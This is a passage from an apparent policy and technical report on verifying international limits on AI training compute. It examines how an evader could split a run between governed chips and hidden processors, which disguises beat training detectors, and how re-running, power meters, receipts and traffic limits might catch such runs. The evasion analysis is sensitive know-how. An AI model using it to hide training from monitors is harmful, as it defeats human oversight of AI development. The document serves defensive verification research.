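*Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) gives the error in a gradient estimated from forward passes along random directions. With d weights and n directions, the expected squared error is about (d − 1)/n times the squared length of the gradient, so n must grow in proportion to d to hold the error steady. The computation in each forward pass also grows in proportion to d, so the computation per update grows with d². A model ten times larger needs a hundred times as much computation per update, compared with ten times as much under backpropagation (the standard method, which uses a backward pass).

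In *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute*, Ma, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured how closely a gradient estimate from two forward passes aligns with the true gradient, where 1 is perfect alignment and 0 is none. The expected magnitude of this alignment is √(2/(πd)) for d trainable weights, whatever the model has learned. That is about 0.00004 for 355 million weights and about 0.0009 for a LoRA with about 790,000 trainable weights on the same model. Fine-tuning can be limited to a small set of weights in this way, but pretraining has to change every weight.

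### Attempts at pretraining

Ma and colleagues tried zeroth-order pretraining on a 355-million-weight model with the GPT-2 architecture. The loss stalled near 8.5, while backpropagation with the AdamW optimiser brought it below 3.0 in the same number of steps. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to a probability of about 5 per cent for the right token, and 8.5 to about 0.02 per cent. The zeroth-order run barely improved after the first few thousand steps, so more of the same training would not have closed the gap.

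Chaubard and colleagues avoid the problem by splitting the model into experts that train separately on different parts of the data, so that each estimate covers fewer weights. They tested models with about 8.44 million weights in total on a budget of 150 GPU-hours. Two experts reached a loss of 1.76 per byte of text, against 2.00 to 2.11 for zeroth-order training of one undivided model. Eight experts reached 1.71, and 256 reached 1.68 but took about 60 times as much computation as eight. The experts cannot learn from each other's data. Chaubard and colleagues also list work by others on models of 20 million weights and on GPT-2 Small, which has about 124 million.

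Evolution strategies, a closely related method, make many randomly altered copies of a model (the population), score each one, and move the weights towards the copies that scored best. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, made this much faster by giving the alterations a simple structure that lets many copies share most of the arithmetic. They pretrained a small recurrent network, with six layers and 256 values per token, to predict text one character at a time. With about a million copies, it reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte, against 3.58 for a transformer of similar dimensions trained with backpropagation. However, it used around 180 times as many GPU-hours, and the transformer was a weak baseline because it was trained using plain gradient descent with only 16 passages per step.

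Forward-only training could run entirely on governed chips, so a verifier can judge such a multiple by comparing it with the ratio of governed to ungoverned capacity. If 5 per cent of the hardware is ungoverned, forward-only training beats ordinary training on the ungoverned chips only if it needs less than 19 times as much compute as backpropagation, and a multiple of 180 is far too high. If only 0.1 per cent is ungoverned, the break-even multiple is 999, and forward-only training would beat ordinary training at a multiple of 180. The multiple would not stay at 180 for a large model, however, because the number of copies or directions has to grow with the number of weights. No published result brings forward-only pretraining near the scale the treaties are concerned with.

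Forward passes can also speed up pretraining that still uses backward passes. Ma and colleagues used them to estimate curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as each weight moves. Curvature is used to set the step size for each weight, and a rough estimate is good enough. A training machine computed exact gradients, while other chips ran 1,024 forward passes per step with altered weights. With this method, a model of 770 million weights took 3.9 hours to reach the loss that took 7.5 hours with AdamW. The largest speedup in their tests was 2.2 times.

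That is more than the ceiling of 1.5, which assumes that the governed chips do only the forward passes of the original training method. But the higher figure overstates what governed chips would add, because an evader could run Sophia, an existing method that also uses curvature, on ungoverned processors alone. Sophia's developers report that it halves the number of steps for about 5 per cent more computation, though Ma and colleagues found that its curvature steps take longer than that suggests. Their own method also has to send the full weights to the helping chips and receive a vector as large as the gradient at every step. For the 70-billion-weight model, that is 140 gigabytes each way, which a traffic cap would stop. Ma and colleagues emulated the helping chips on a single server and tested no model larger than 1.5 billion weights.

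### The Forward-Forward algorithm

Geoffrey Hinton's Forward-Forward algorithm of 2022 trains each layer separately. It runs the network on real and corrupted examples and adjusts each layer so that the sum of its squared activations is high for real data and low for corrupted data. No gradient passes between layers, but each layer still computes a gradient for its own weights, so in the earlier notation the method drops EWᵀ and keeps XᵀE. It needs a forward pass and a weight gradient for both a real and a corrupted example, which takes about four forward units, compared with three for backpropagation.

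The forward-forward algorithm performs poorly even on small problems. *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* (2026) reports that the original version scores about 59 per cent on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, roughly 35 points below a convolutional network trained with backpropagation. The largest language model in *The Price of Locality* (2026), a study of why the method underperforms, was trained on 2.48 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the 2.4 trillion that would bring a 70-billion-weight model to the draft treaty's ban.

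Spyra and Dzwinel (2025), in *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation*, measured energy use on an A100 in almost 1,000 runs with small image networks. Forward-Forward used 4.1 to 6.3 times as much energy as backpropagation. Mono-Forward, a later variant that gives each layer its own classifier and trains the layers one after another, used 12.5 to 19.9 per cent less energy than backpropagation on networks of about 14 million weights, with the same number of passes over the data. Its accuracy matched backpropagation's on one of the two image sets and was about one point lower on the other. These networks kept the chip busy less than a fifth of the time even under backpropagation, so the saving may not carry over to the fully loaded chips of a large training run. When trained until it stopped improving, Mono-Forward was 4 to 5 points more accurate than backpropagation but needed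 3.5 to 4.5 times as many passes over the data.

### Fine-tuning with forward passes alone

Forward-only methods work much better on models that are already pretrained. They also need less memory than ordinary training. *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) estimates that OPT-30B, a model with 30 billion weights, needs 60 gigabytes for zeroth-order training, which is forward-only, and 600 for ordinary training with Adam. It also acknowledges that zeroth-order methods have learned more slowly than backpropagation.

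Training without backward passes takes a lot of computation even on small tasks. *AIM-ZO* (2026) reports using about 40,000 forward evaluations to teach a model of 2.7 billion weights to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy reached 61 to 65 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. The same number of operations would be enough for about 13,000 ordinary training steps on batches of the same size.

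Evolution strategies have produced stronger results. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They changed all the weights and used only 30 altered copies of the model per update. A Qwen model of 3 billion weights went from 10.0 to 60.5 per cent accuracy, while the best reinforcement learning result was 32.5 per cent. A Llama model of 8 billion weights went from 8.1 to 61.2 per cent, while the best reinforcement learning result was 51.3 per cent.

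If the d² argument applied in full, a population of 30 would be far too small for billions of weights. Qiu and colleagues call the result counterintuitive. This may be because a pretrained model already contains most of what the task requires, so many different small changes improve it and the search doesn't have to find one precise direction. Pretraining starts from random weights, so it lacks this advantage.

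Sarkar and colleagues also fine-tuned larger models, mostly of the recurrent RWKV family. With the same hardware and time, a model of 1.5 billion weights reached 35 per cent on Countdown with their method and 23 per cent with GRPO. Their method also improved a model of 14 billion weights from 13 to 30 per cent on the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, after 12 hours on 32 GPUs. They could not compare this result with GRPO, because the extra memory for Adam made GRPO infeasible at that size.

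Such a run would need no ungoverned processors. Each copy's score is a single number, so the chips would exchange little data, and a traffic cap aimed at gradients or activations would not catch the run. The draft treaty's broad definition of training would still cover it, and an allow list that permitted only certified weights would block it.

The results so far cover narrow tasks, mostly arithmetic puzzles and school mathematics. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) criticises Qiu and colleagues for relying largely on one dataset and for not thoroughly examining how the model deteriorated during training. As its title indicates, models trained this way can lose abilities they had before. An evader might accept that loss to get a better puzzle solver, but it would be a serious drawback when trying to make a generally more capable model.

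## What a count of operations on governed chips would show

Laws that regulate AI models by the size of their training count all the operations used, whatever kind of chip they run on and wherever it is. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe the two best-known examples. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. In the United States, Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, required reports on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A meter on governed chips counts only the operations on those chips, so it would undercount a training run split between governed and ungoverned chips.

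### How much of a run the meter would register

If governed chips do all the forward passes of a pretraining run and ungoverned processors do all the backward passes, the meter counts one third of the operations the training needs. With full recomputation, the ungoverned processors perform three operations for every one on the governed chips, so the meter counts a quarter of the operations executed.

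The reading can be even lower if the evader has few governed chips. In the earlier example with U = 300 and G = 60, the run uses 360 forward units per second and the meter counts 60 of them, or one sixth.

The meter would register a larger share of the operations in other kinds of training. The share would be about half with a LoRA, and five sixths if the developer trained only the last tenth of the layers. In reinforcement learning with k = 12, governed chips that only generate the rollouts do 12 of the 15 units per token, or 80 per cent.

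If the meter registers a share f of the operations, and the ungoverned processors are busy throughout, the evader's gain is 1/(1 − f). A share of one third means a gain of 1.5, and a share of 80 per cent means a gain of 5. The meter therefore misses the largest share of the operations when the governed chips help the evader least.

### A run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

If a meter records 10²⁶ FLOP, all from the forward passes of a single pretraining run, the backward passes would add 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on ungoverned processors, for a total of 3 × 10²⁶. An accelerator that sustains 400 trillion FLOP per second, about 40 per cent of an H100's peak in 16-bit arithmetic, performs 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days. At that rate, the ungoverned part of the run would need about 64,000 accelerators for 90 days, and the governed part about 32,000.

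The 64,000 hidden accelerators could do the whole run alone in 135 days, so the governed chips save the evader 45 days. A verifier who trusted the meter would underestimate the size of the run by a factor of three. But the run is possible only because the evader has a hidden cluster that draws roughly 64 megawatts, more than six times the size at which satellites reliably find clusters, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. If the hidden accelerators were short of memory and used full recomputation, they would need 180 days alone and 135 days in a split run, and the meter would still show 10²⁶ operations.

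The hidden cluster is much smaller under a lower limit. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, where the draft treaty's ban begins, the backward passes would take about 210 such accelerators 90 days. The same accelerators could do the whole run without governed chips in 135 days. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, written by the treaty's drafters, acknowledges that unmonitored chips would remain a problem for the treaty's limits, especially in large covert clusters.

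### What the counting rules include

A threshold needs rules on which operations count. The most detailed official rules are in the annex to the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, published its own recommendations in a brief, *Measuring Training Compute*. Two academic proposals address the same question. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* as outside experts advising the Commission's research centre, and Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) wrote *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* for policymakers in general.

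| Rules | Backward passes | Recomputed operations | Synthetic data | Discarded runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Counted | Excluded | Counted unless public | Excluded if only people learned from them |
| Frontier Model Forum | No specific rule | Excluded | No rule | Excluded |
| Erben and colleagues | Counted | No rule in their measuring guidance | Excluded if reusable | Excluded |
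| Casper and colleagues | No specific rule, but all compute counts | Counted | Counted | Counted |

The Commission and Erben and colleagues both use the 6-FLOP rule, so two thirds of their total for pretraining comes from the backward pass. The Frontier Model Forum gives no formula and no weight for backward passes. It lets developers work from the model's architecture or multiply chip-days by peak speed, and either method would normally include backward passes. Casper and colleagues would count all the computation that a developer spends on the way to the final system, so they don't mention backward passes separately.

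The rules differ most on recomputation. The Frontier Model Forum leaves it out because it saves memory without making the model more capable. Casper and colleagues object that developers could exploit such exclusions to game the count. In the example, the total under the Commission's rules is 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP whether or not the hidden accelerators recompute activations. Casper and colleagues would count 4 × 10²⁶ if the accelerators used full recomputation. None of the four rules would put the size of the run at 10²⁶ FLOP, the meter's reading.

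How a count treats synthetic data matters when training consists largely of forward passes. Under the European Commission's annex, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the computation for all 100. The annex doesn't mention reinforcement learning, but rollouts seem to fit its description of non-public synthetic data. If so, a developer that trained on one rollout in four would have to count the computation for all four. Erben and colleagues would also count rollouts. They exclude synthetic data that could train any model but include computation whose output depends on the current state of the model in training.

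Distillation remains a gap because the Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher model. Casper and colleagues would include it unless the teacher was an open model that the developer obtained for free. Pistillo and Villalobos wrote that it was unclear whether the American order counted fine-tuning, and recommended counting it once it exceeded 15 per cent of the original training compute.

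The Commission also accepts estimates that a developer judges to be within 30 per cent, and the Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5 per cent. Leaving out the backward passes of pretraining would lower the total by 67 per cent, far more than either margin allows. Both bodies count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, so an 8-bit operation in a forward pass on a governed chip counts the same as a 32-bit operation in a backward pass on a server CPU.

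### Estimating a run without relying on the developer

All these rules depend on the developer's own figures. A verifier who doubts those figures could compare two estimates, one from the model's size and the number of training tokens, and one from the number of chips, their peak speed, their running time and their utilisation (the share of peak speed they achieve). For 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Much of the uncertainty comes from utilisation. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a family of language models, uses the Commission's hardware formula to estimate 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP for its largest model, about 2.2 times the result of assuming 30 per cent utilisation throughout.

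For a split run, the hardware estimate from governed chips would be a third of the estimate from the model and its tokens. This threefold gap is more than two standard deviations above the average in the 23 models, so it should prompt questions. But Erben and colleagues suggest treating a mismatch as evidence of non-compliance only when it exceeds about a factor of ten, which a split run's would not. An evader could also understate the number of tokens to make the two estimates agree.

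Erben and colleagues also suggest asking cloud companies how much computation their customers use. They acknowledge that a determined developer could defeat this by splitting its work between several providers. Splitting the work between cloud providers and a hidden cluster would have the same effect.

Electricity meters are harder to falsify than a developer's records, because an inspector can install them outside the chips. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how much undeclared work such a meter could rule out on Nvidia A100s. The operator declares a quantity of computation, and the verifier sees only the total power draw. The energy used per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. The operator can therefore reduce the energy used for the declared work and use the savings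 for hidden work. The operator can also hide more operations by using a low-precision format. An A100 can perform twice as many operations per second in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic, so hidden 8-bit work in half of the machine's time can equal its full 16-bit capacity.

Kimpson and colleagues found that the power readings couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity in the declared format. This upper bound assumes that each unknown takes the value that most favours the cheater. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 0.41 times the capacity. The upper bound fell to 0.059 times the capacity if the verifier could rerun the declared work under known conditions and the strictest of the paper's other restrictions applied.

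Even this best case is too imprecise to detect the forward passes of many split runs. In the earlier example with 5 per cent of the hardware ungoverned, forward passes for pretraining took 2.6 per cent of the governed chips' capacity, less than half of the 5.9 per cent that could go unnoticed. The evader might not even need to hide them, since it could declare them as inference. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the declared computation took place and leave checking this to other methods. Even a perfect count would then match the false declaration, and it would not include the backward passes, which run on ungoverned processors.

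A regulator could also estimate the size of a training run from the finished model's test scores, as Erben and colleagues suggest, because larger runs generally produce better models. This would work wherever the operations took place, but only if the regulator could test the model, and the estimate would be rough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute cites research finding that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, and thinks the recent trend is faster. At the threefold rate, a model from a split run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would score about as well as one from an honest run of 10²⁶ FLOP that used methods a year more advanced.

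Records attached to the data would reveal a split run more directly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that a secure processor beside each chip issue a "receipt" with every set of activations, gradients or weights, recording how much computation went into producing it. Adding up the receipts back to the model's random starting weights would give the run's total computation. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says the log must also cover data entering from outside the metered cluster, because an operator could otherwise disguise the results of unmetered computation as ordinary input.

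In a split run, updated weights would reach the governed chips after every step without valid receipts, because the processors that computed them were not part of the system. The verifier could detect the problem without estimating the missing two thirds. The scheme would need an exception for existing models, whose weights also lack receipts, and the evader might try to pass off its updated weights as an existing model. The scheme also depends on tamper-resistant hardware that, according to Kimpson and colleagues, does not yet exist.

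### Whether to multiply forward operations by three

A verifier might try to correct the undercount by multiplying the forward operations on governed chips by three. This would give the right total if other evidence showed that the operations were the forward passes of a pretraining run. In the example, it would change the count from 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It would also expose a run that an evader had kept just below a limit, such as one with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on governed chips and a true total of 1.2 × 10²⁶.

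Multiplying the forward operations of every governed chip by three would make legitimate inference look like illegal training. If 26 accelerators each ran at 400 trillion FLOP per second while serving customers for a year, they would perform 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Three times that is about 10²⁴, the level of the draft treaty's ban. Chips that generate text usually run more slowly, but even at a fifteenth of that speed, roughly the figure for the generating chips in *Olmo 3*, about 400 accelerators would reach the same level. Without the multiplier, it would still take only about 80 accelerators at the higher speed or 1,200 at the lower one. The error comes from counting all of a company's inference as part of one training run, and the verifier would need some other way to tell which forward passes were.

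A multiplier of 3 is also wrong for many kinds of training. It should be about 2 for a LoRA and 1.2 for training the last tenth of the layers. In reinforcement learning with k = 12, tripling the 12 units of generation that the meter registers gives 36, but the true total is 15. In pretraining with few governed chips, tripling the reading gives too low a total. With U = 300 and G = 60, it gives 180 forward units per second, half the true figure.

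An estimate of the hidden hardware gives a more reliable limit on the size of a run. In pretraining, a split run can't exceed 1.5 times the operations that the ungoverned processors could perform in the time available. If a verifier is confident that an evader has at most 5,000 hidden accelerators, each performing 400 trillion FLOP per second, they could perform 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. The largest possible pretraining run is then about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below 10²⁶. For reinforcement learning with k = 12, the multiplier is 5 and the largest run is about 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, including the rollouts. These limits don't depend on meter readings from the governed chips, but they are only as accurate as the verifier's estimate of the hidden stock.

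## Whether monitors still recognise training without its backward pass

Counting operations on governed chips misses backward passes run elsewhere, but a monitor could also try to recognise training by its physical effects, such as the power a chip draws. Several groups tested this in 2026, and their detectors worked well when whole training steps ran on the monitored chips. In a split run, the governed chips would run only forward passes, as they do in inference, so splitting might make training harder to recognise as well as somewhat faster.

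### Four ways to detect training

The largest test used readings that Nvidia's chips already produce. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine measurements once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and traffic between the chip and its server. They made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, a data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as cryptocurrency mining. They built a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to tell training from everything else using 30 seconds of readings at a time.

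The detector was right 98.2 per cent of the time on runs it had not been trained on. It missed 1.1 per cent of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.1 per cent of other windows. At that false-positive rate, a chip doing no training would set off about 88 false alarms a day, so a regulator would have to combine many windows before acting.

Nearly half of the training runs were disguised. To test the detector on unfamiliar disguises, Rahman and Tajdari withheld one family of disguises at a time and trained it on the rest. Its accuracy on the withheld family averaged 95.2 per cent, or 92.2 per cent when including evaders who could inspect an earlier version of the detector. Accuracy was below 90 per cent for five of the 20 families, and the lowest was 42.6 per cent.

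The detector's signal comes from the whole training step. In the version that Rahman and Tajdari propose to deploy, the part that separates training from inference relies on how power and memory use rise, fall and repeat, not on their absolute levels. They tested at most eight GPUs at once, all made by Nvidia, and assumed nobody could tamper with the readings.

An operator who controls a chip's software could fake those readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and sampling it ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models of 4 to 21 billion weights and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their detector separated training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy on models left out of its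 training data.

The weight update stood out most because memory speed limits it, so the chip draws less current than during the forward and backward passes. Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded training disguised in four ways, which cut its speed by 28 to 69 per cent. When they withheld one disguise at a time from the detector's training data, the detector caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of them and between 48 and 88 per cent under the fourth. Adding a rule based on the update's dip in current raised detection under the fourth to at least 98 per cent. They compare their results with an average of 98.2 per cent for Rahman and Tajdari's detector on unseen disguises, but the correct figure for that comparison is 92.2 per cent.

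A single meter on a data centre's power supply would be simpler to install and guard than a probe on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied what such a meter could detect. Chips that train together compute at high power, draw less while they exchange gradients, and repeat the cycle about once a second. The frequency of this cycle drifts, so the researchers used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that tracks a changing frequency. In simulation, it detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The meter needed only two readings a second.

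Only one of eight disguises often defeated the method, and the strongest form of that disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87 per cent of runs disguised this way, with false alarms on about 0.1 per cent of days of honest use. In a test with a small model, the disguise raised the computation needed to reach the same loss by 93 to 267 per cent.

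All the power readings came from a computer model. The training half of the model is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference half themselves and have not checked it against real data. The false-alarm rate at an actual data centre could be quite different.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji et al., 2026) considers a harder case, in which the verifier can trust neither the chip nor its server. The verifier sends the chip puzzles and times the answers, which arrive late if other work is competing for the same circuits. In tests on two Nvidia chips, the T4 and the H100, running larger language models alongside the puzzles generally caused longer delays. A separate test checks whether a block of random data is still in the chip's own memory.

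These probes respond to any heavy use of the chip. All the language models in the experiments were running inference, so the results show that a verifier can tell when a chip is busy, but not that it can tell training from inference. Monfared and colleagues also did not measure how often the probes would raise false alarms or miss a violation.

### What a governed chip would still reveal

None of the four studies tested a split run. The last column of this table is therefore a deduction from where each signal arises.

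| Signal | Study | Where it arises in training | On governed chips in a split run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern of chip readings over time | Rahman and Tajdari | The whole step | Changed, with only the forward part left |
| Dip in supply current | Gargiulo and Kulp | The weight update | Gone |
| Rhythm in a data centre's power | Kimpson and colleagues | Synchronised steps | Possibly still there, but weaker |
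| Slow answers to puzzles | Monfared and colleagues | Any heavy computation | Still there, but the same for inference |

Gargiulo and Kulp's list of workloads contains the closest thing to a test. Their "inference" recordings are of forward passes over batches of the same size as in training, with no text generation. A governed chip would do almost exactly the same work in a split run. The detector learned to classify this work as inference, so it would probably classify the governed half of a split run as inference too.

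Rahman and Tajdari ran a network forward without its backward pass, but only to test a simpler rule than their full detector. The rule flags a chip when the ratio of operations it performs to data it reads from memory is typical of training. They tried 286 non-training settings on an H100, and 101 fell within the training range. Nine of the 286 were the forward-only runs, on an image network. The experiment shows that the simple rule fails, but not how their full detector would classify forward-only work.

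A split run would also produce signals that ordinary training does not. A chip sending out activations would export far more data than one serving text. Two of Rahman and Tajdari's nine readings measure traffic between the chip and its server, so the exports should be easy to see. Their detector has had no examples of such exports to learn from, but a simple limit on traffic would catch them without it. Rollouts for reinforcement learning would not stand out this way, because they are text.

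The power rhythm might remain if the governed chips process a batch together, pause for new weights and start again. But Kimpson and colleagues warn that legitimate inference run in synchronised batches, such as a bulk evaluation of a model, may have a similar rhythm. If so, an alarm would be a reason to investigate but only weak evidence of training.

The rhythm might also be too faint to notice. Kimpson and colleagues mostly simulated a training run that took 90 per cent of the data centre's computing power, and the smallest share they tried was 20 per cent. When 5 per cent of a developer's hardware is ungoverned, the forward passes of a split pretraining run take up only 2.6 per cent of the governed capacity. The simulated data centre has small background training runs that together take up 5 per cent, and the alarm threshold is too high for them to trigger. Separate meters on each row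 of servers would give the verifier a better chance of noticing the rhythm, since the forward passes could be a larger share of one row's power.

A verifier could also compare the chip's behaviour with what its operator says it is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) does this with separate current signatures for reading a prompt, generating text and idling. Hidden training is harder to disguise from such a check, because it must resemble the declared kind of work and not just look different from training. The forward passes of a split run would still satisfy the check if the operator declared them as prompt reading, because the calculation is the same.

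### Can an evader hide the energy?

Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy is the one signal an evader can't remove. Training on a token takes about three times the operations, and therefore the energy, of a forward pass. An evader can move the energy use around or train less, but can't reduce the total for a given amount of training.

The run as a whole uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same number of tokens. The run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP described earlier would occupy 96,000 accelerators for 90 days and, at about a kilowatt each, use roughly 207 gigawatt-hours of electricity. If the run were split, the hidden site would use 138 of those, and the meter at the declared data centre would show only 69, the same as for honest inference. A verifier could therefore use total energy to detect the training only by finding and metering the hidden site.

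The threefold ratio is hard to use even when all the training happens on governed chips. The verifier would have to know how many tokens the chips had processed, which an operator could overstate. Honest inference also varies widely in energy per token. In the *Olmo 3* run described earlier, generating a token took about five times as much chip time as training on it. Unless the generating chips drew less than about a fifth as much power as the training chips, honest generation would have used more energy per token than training.

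### Re-running a sample of declared inference

Some checks don't require the verifier to recognise a backward pass. In one, the operator declares the model, input and output of every job, and the verifier reruns a random sample of jobs on hardware it trusts. If the results differ, the chip was not doing the declared work.

The check could expose a split pretraining run because its weights change after every update. If the evader claimed to be running a fixed, approved model, rerun jobs would not reproduce the original results. If it truthfully declared each new set of weights, the records would contain thousands of slightly different versions of one model, and the verifier could tell that someone was training it.

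Ordinary numerical noise makes the comparison harder, because chips round numbers as they calculate and the rounding can vary with the hardware and how jobs are grouped. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers requested 1,000 answers to the same prompt with the same random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. Answers that began identically could still diverge. The paper attributes much of the variation in hosted models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, to small differences in the computing environment.

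Researchers have found two ways to deal with the numerical noise that can make repeated runs differ. The method in *DiFR* (2025) tolerates some noise and requires no extra work from the provider. It compares each generated token with the prediction of a trusted copy of the model that uses the same seed. After 300 tokens, it detected when a provider had secretly rounded the weights to 4 bits with a score above 0.999, where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is guessing. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that current inference software gives identical results, down to the last bit, if the verifier knows all the settings that affect rounding. A repeated job then either passes or fails, and an operator can't blame a mismatch on noise.

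Neither result shows how soon re-running would expose a model in training. A single update might change the weights too little for a noise-tolerant method to detect. Pretraining starts from random weights, though, so for most of the run the model would be very different from any approved one. A bit-exact comparison should detect even a small update if the verifier re-runs enough of the output for the change to affect the result.

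The verifier may need to repeat only a small sample of jobs. Suppose it picks jobs in proportion to the computation they use, and every false declaration fails when repeated. If 2.6 per cent of the declared computation is really the forward half of a training run, repeating 114 jobs gives a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false declaration. If only 0.1 per cent of the hardware is ungoverned, the split run uses about 0.05 per cent of the governed capacity, and the verifier needs about 6,000 jobs for the same chance, which is still few for a large data centre.

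Doing this between rival states is much harder than doing it in a laboratory. The most detailed plan is Cankaya's working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Devices on the data centre's network cables would hash all passing traffic and send the verifier only the hashes, which are short codes that identify data without revealing it. The operator would keep the data and, when the verifier picked some of the hashes, supply the matching data to a sealed room inside its own facility. Computers belonging to each side would repeat the job there, and only a verdict that both had reached would leave the room.

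Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the chips it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent, and to use existing parts so that governments could install it in weeks or months. Nobody has built the system yet, and Cankaya lists several unsolved problems. Much of the traffic on a server's cables has nothing to do with AI, and it is unclear whether an operator could account for all of it. A mismatch might come from a faulty part, so the two sides would need an agreed way to tell accidents from cheating. The system also depends on guards and inspections to stop anyone from bypassing the devices.

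Even a perfect re-run shows only what a chip computed, not what the operator did with the result. If an evader used governed chips to generate synthetic data with a fixed, approved model, every re-run would match the original. Reinforcement learning rollouts would also match, as long as the evader declared the current weights.

### Accounting for computation and memory

Re-running tests only the jobs that an operator declares, so the verifier also needs evidence that the chips did little else. One approach is to subtract the computation in the declared jobs from the most the chips could have done. The difference is an upper limit on the hidden work.

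Nobody can yet measure this part precisely. In their separate study of power readings, Kimpson and colleagues' tightest bound still allowed for hidden work equal to 5.9 per cent of a chip's capacity. Legitimate text generation makes the comparison harder because it leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle.

The effect of a given gap depends on the kind of training. With 5 per cent of the hardware ungoverned, the evader's gain would be:

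| Governed capacity left unexplained | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning, k = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| No accounting | 1.5 | 5 |
| 5.9% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 1.19 | 1.19 |

A gap of 5.9 per cent would not reduce the gain from split pretraining, but it would more than halve the gain in reinforcement learning. If only 0.1 per cent of the hardware were ungoverned, even a gap of 1 per cent would leave the pretraining gain at 1.5. All these figures assume that the evader can't pass off its forward passes as declared work, but accounting without re-running the work would not prevent this.

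A verifier could also check what fills the chips' memory. The weights of the 70-billion-weight model alone would fill most of the memory of two H100s, so a second model won't fit if declared work and random test data already fill the chips. In Monfared and colleagues' version of this test, the verifier stores 60 gigabytes of random data on an H100 and, at unpredictable times, asks for a calculation that uses it. The answer took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data had moved to the server's memory. Running a 72-billion-weight model that was too big for the remaining space pushed some of the test data into the server's memory and slowed the answers.

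The test barely slowed the language models running beside it, but it occupied three quarters of the chip's memory, which an honest operator would want for larger models or more users. Memory accounting also can't show whether the weights on a chip are the declared ones, since a model in training takes the same space as a finished model of the same design, so the verifier would still have to re-run some of the jobs.

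### Limiting each task

The verifier could instead limit the amount of data each task takes in and sends out, and the computation it uses, without needing to know what the task is for. A text task of 10,000 tokens needs about 40 kilobytes for its input and output together, and roughly one forward unit per token.

A split pretraining run could not work within such limits. For a model of GPT-3's size, the activations from 10,000 tokens would be about 400 gigabytes, and the layer inputs alone about 24 gigabytes. The new weights would not fit into a task's input either, since even a LoRA for the 70-billion-weight model would be about 1.1 gigabytes. A cap on a server's total traffic works on the same principle, but a limit on each task would also stop an evader from using the capacity that honest customers leave spare.

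The limits would have to vary with the kind of work, because images and video take far more data than text, and some customers legitimately want a model's internal values instead of its answers. The limits must also be enforced on hardware that the operator can't alter. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype counted bytes but didn't link them to tasks.

Rollouts and synthetic data would fit easily, because they are ordinary text. The useful limit against reinforcement learning is on how often new weights may enter the governed chips. The *MOLT* run described earlier updated its model 12,000 times, about once every 21 seconds. If an operator could load only one new version each day, the same number of updates would take 33 years. An evader could learn from more rollouts between updates, but those rollouts would come from an increasingly outdated model.
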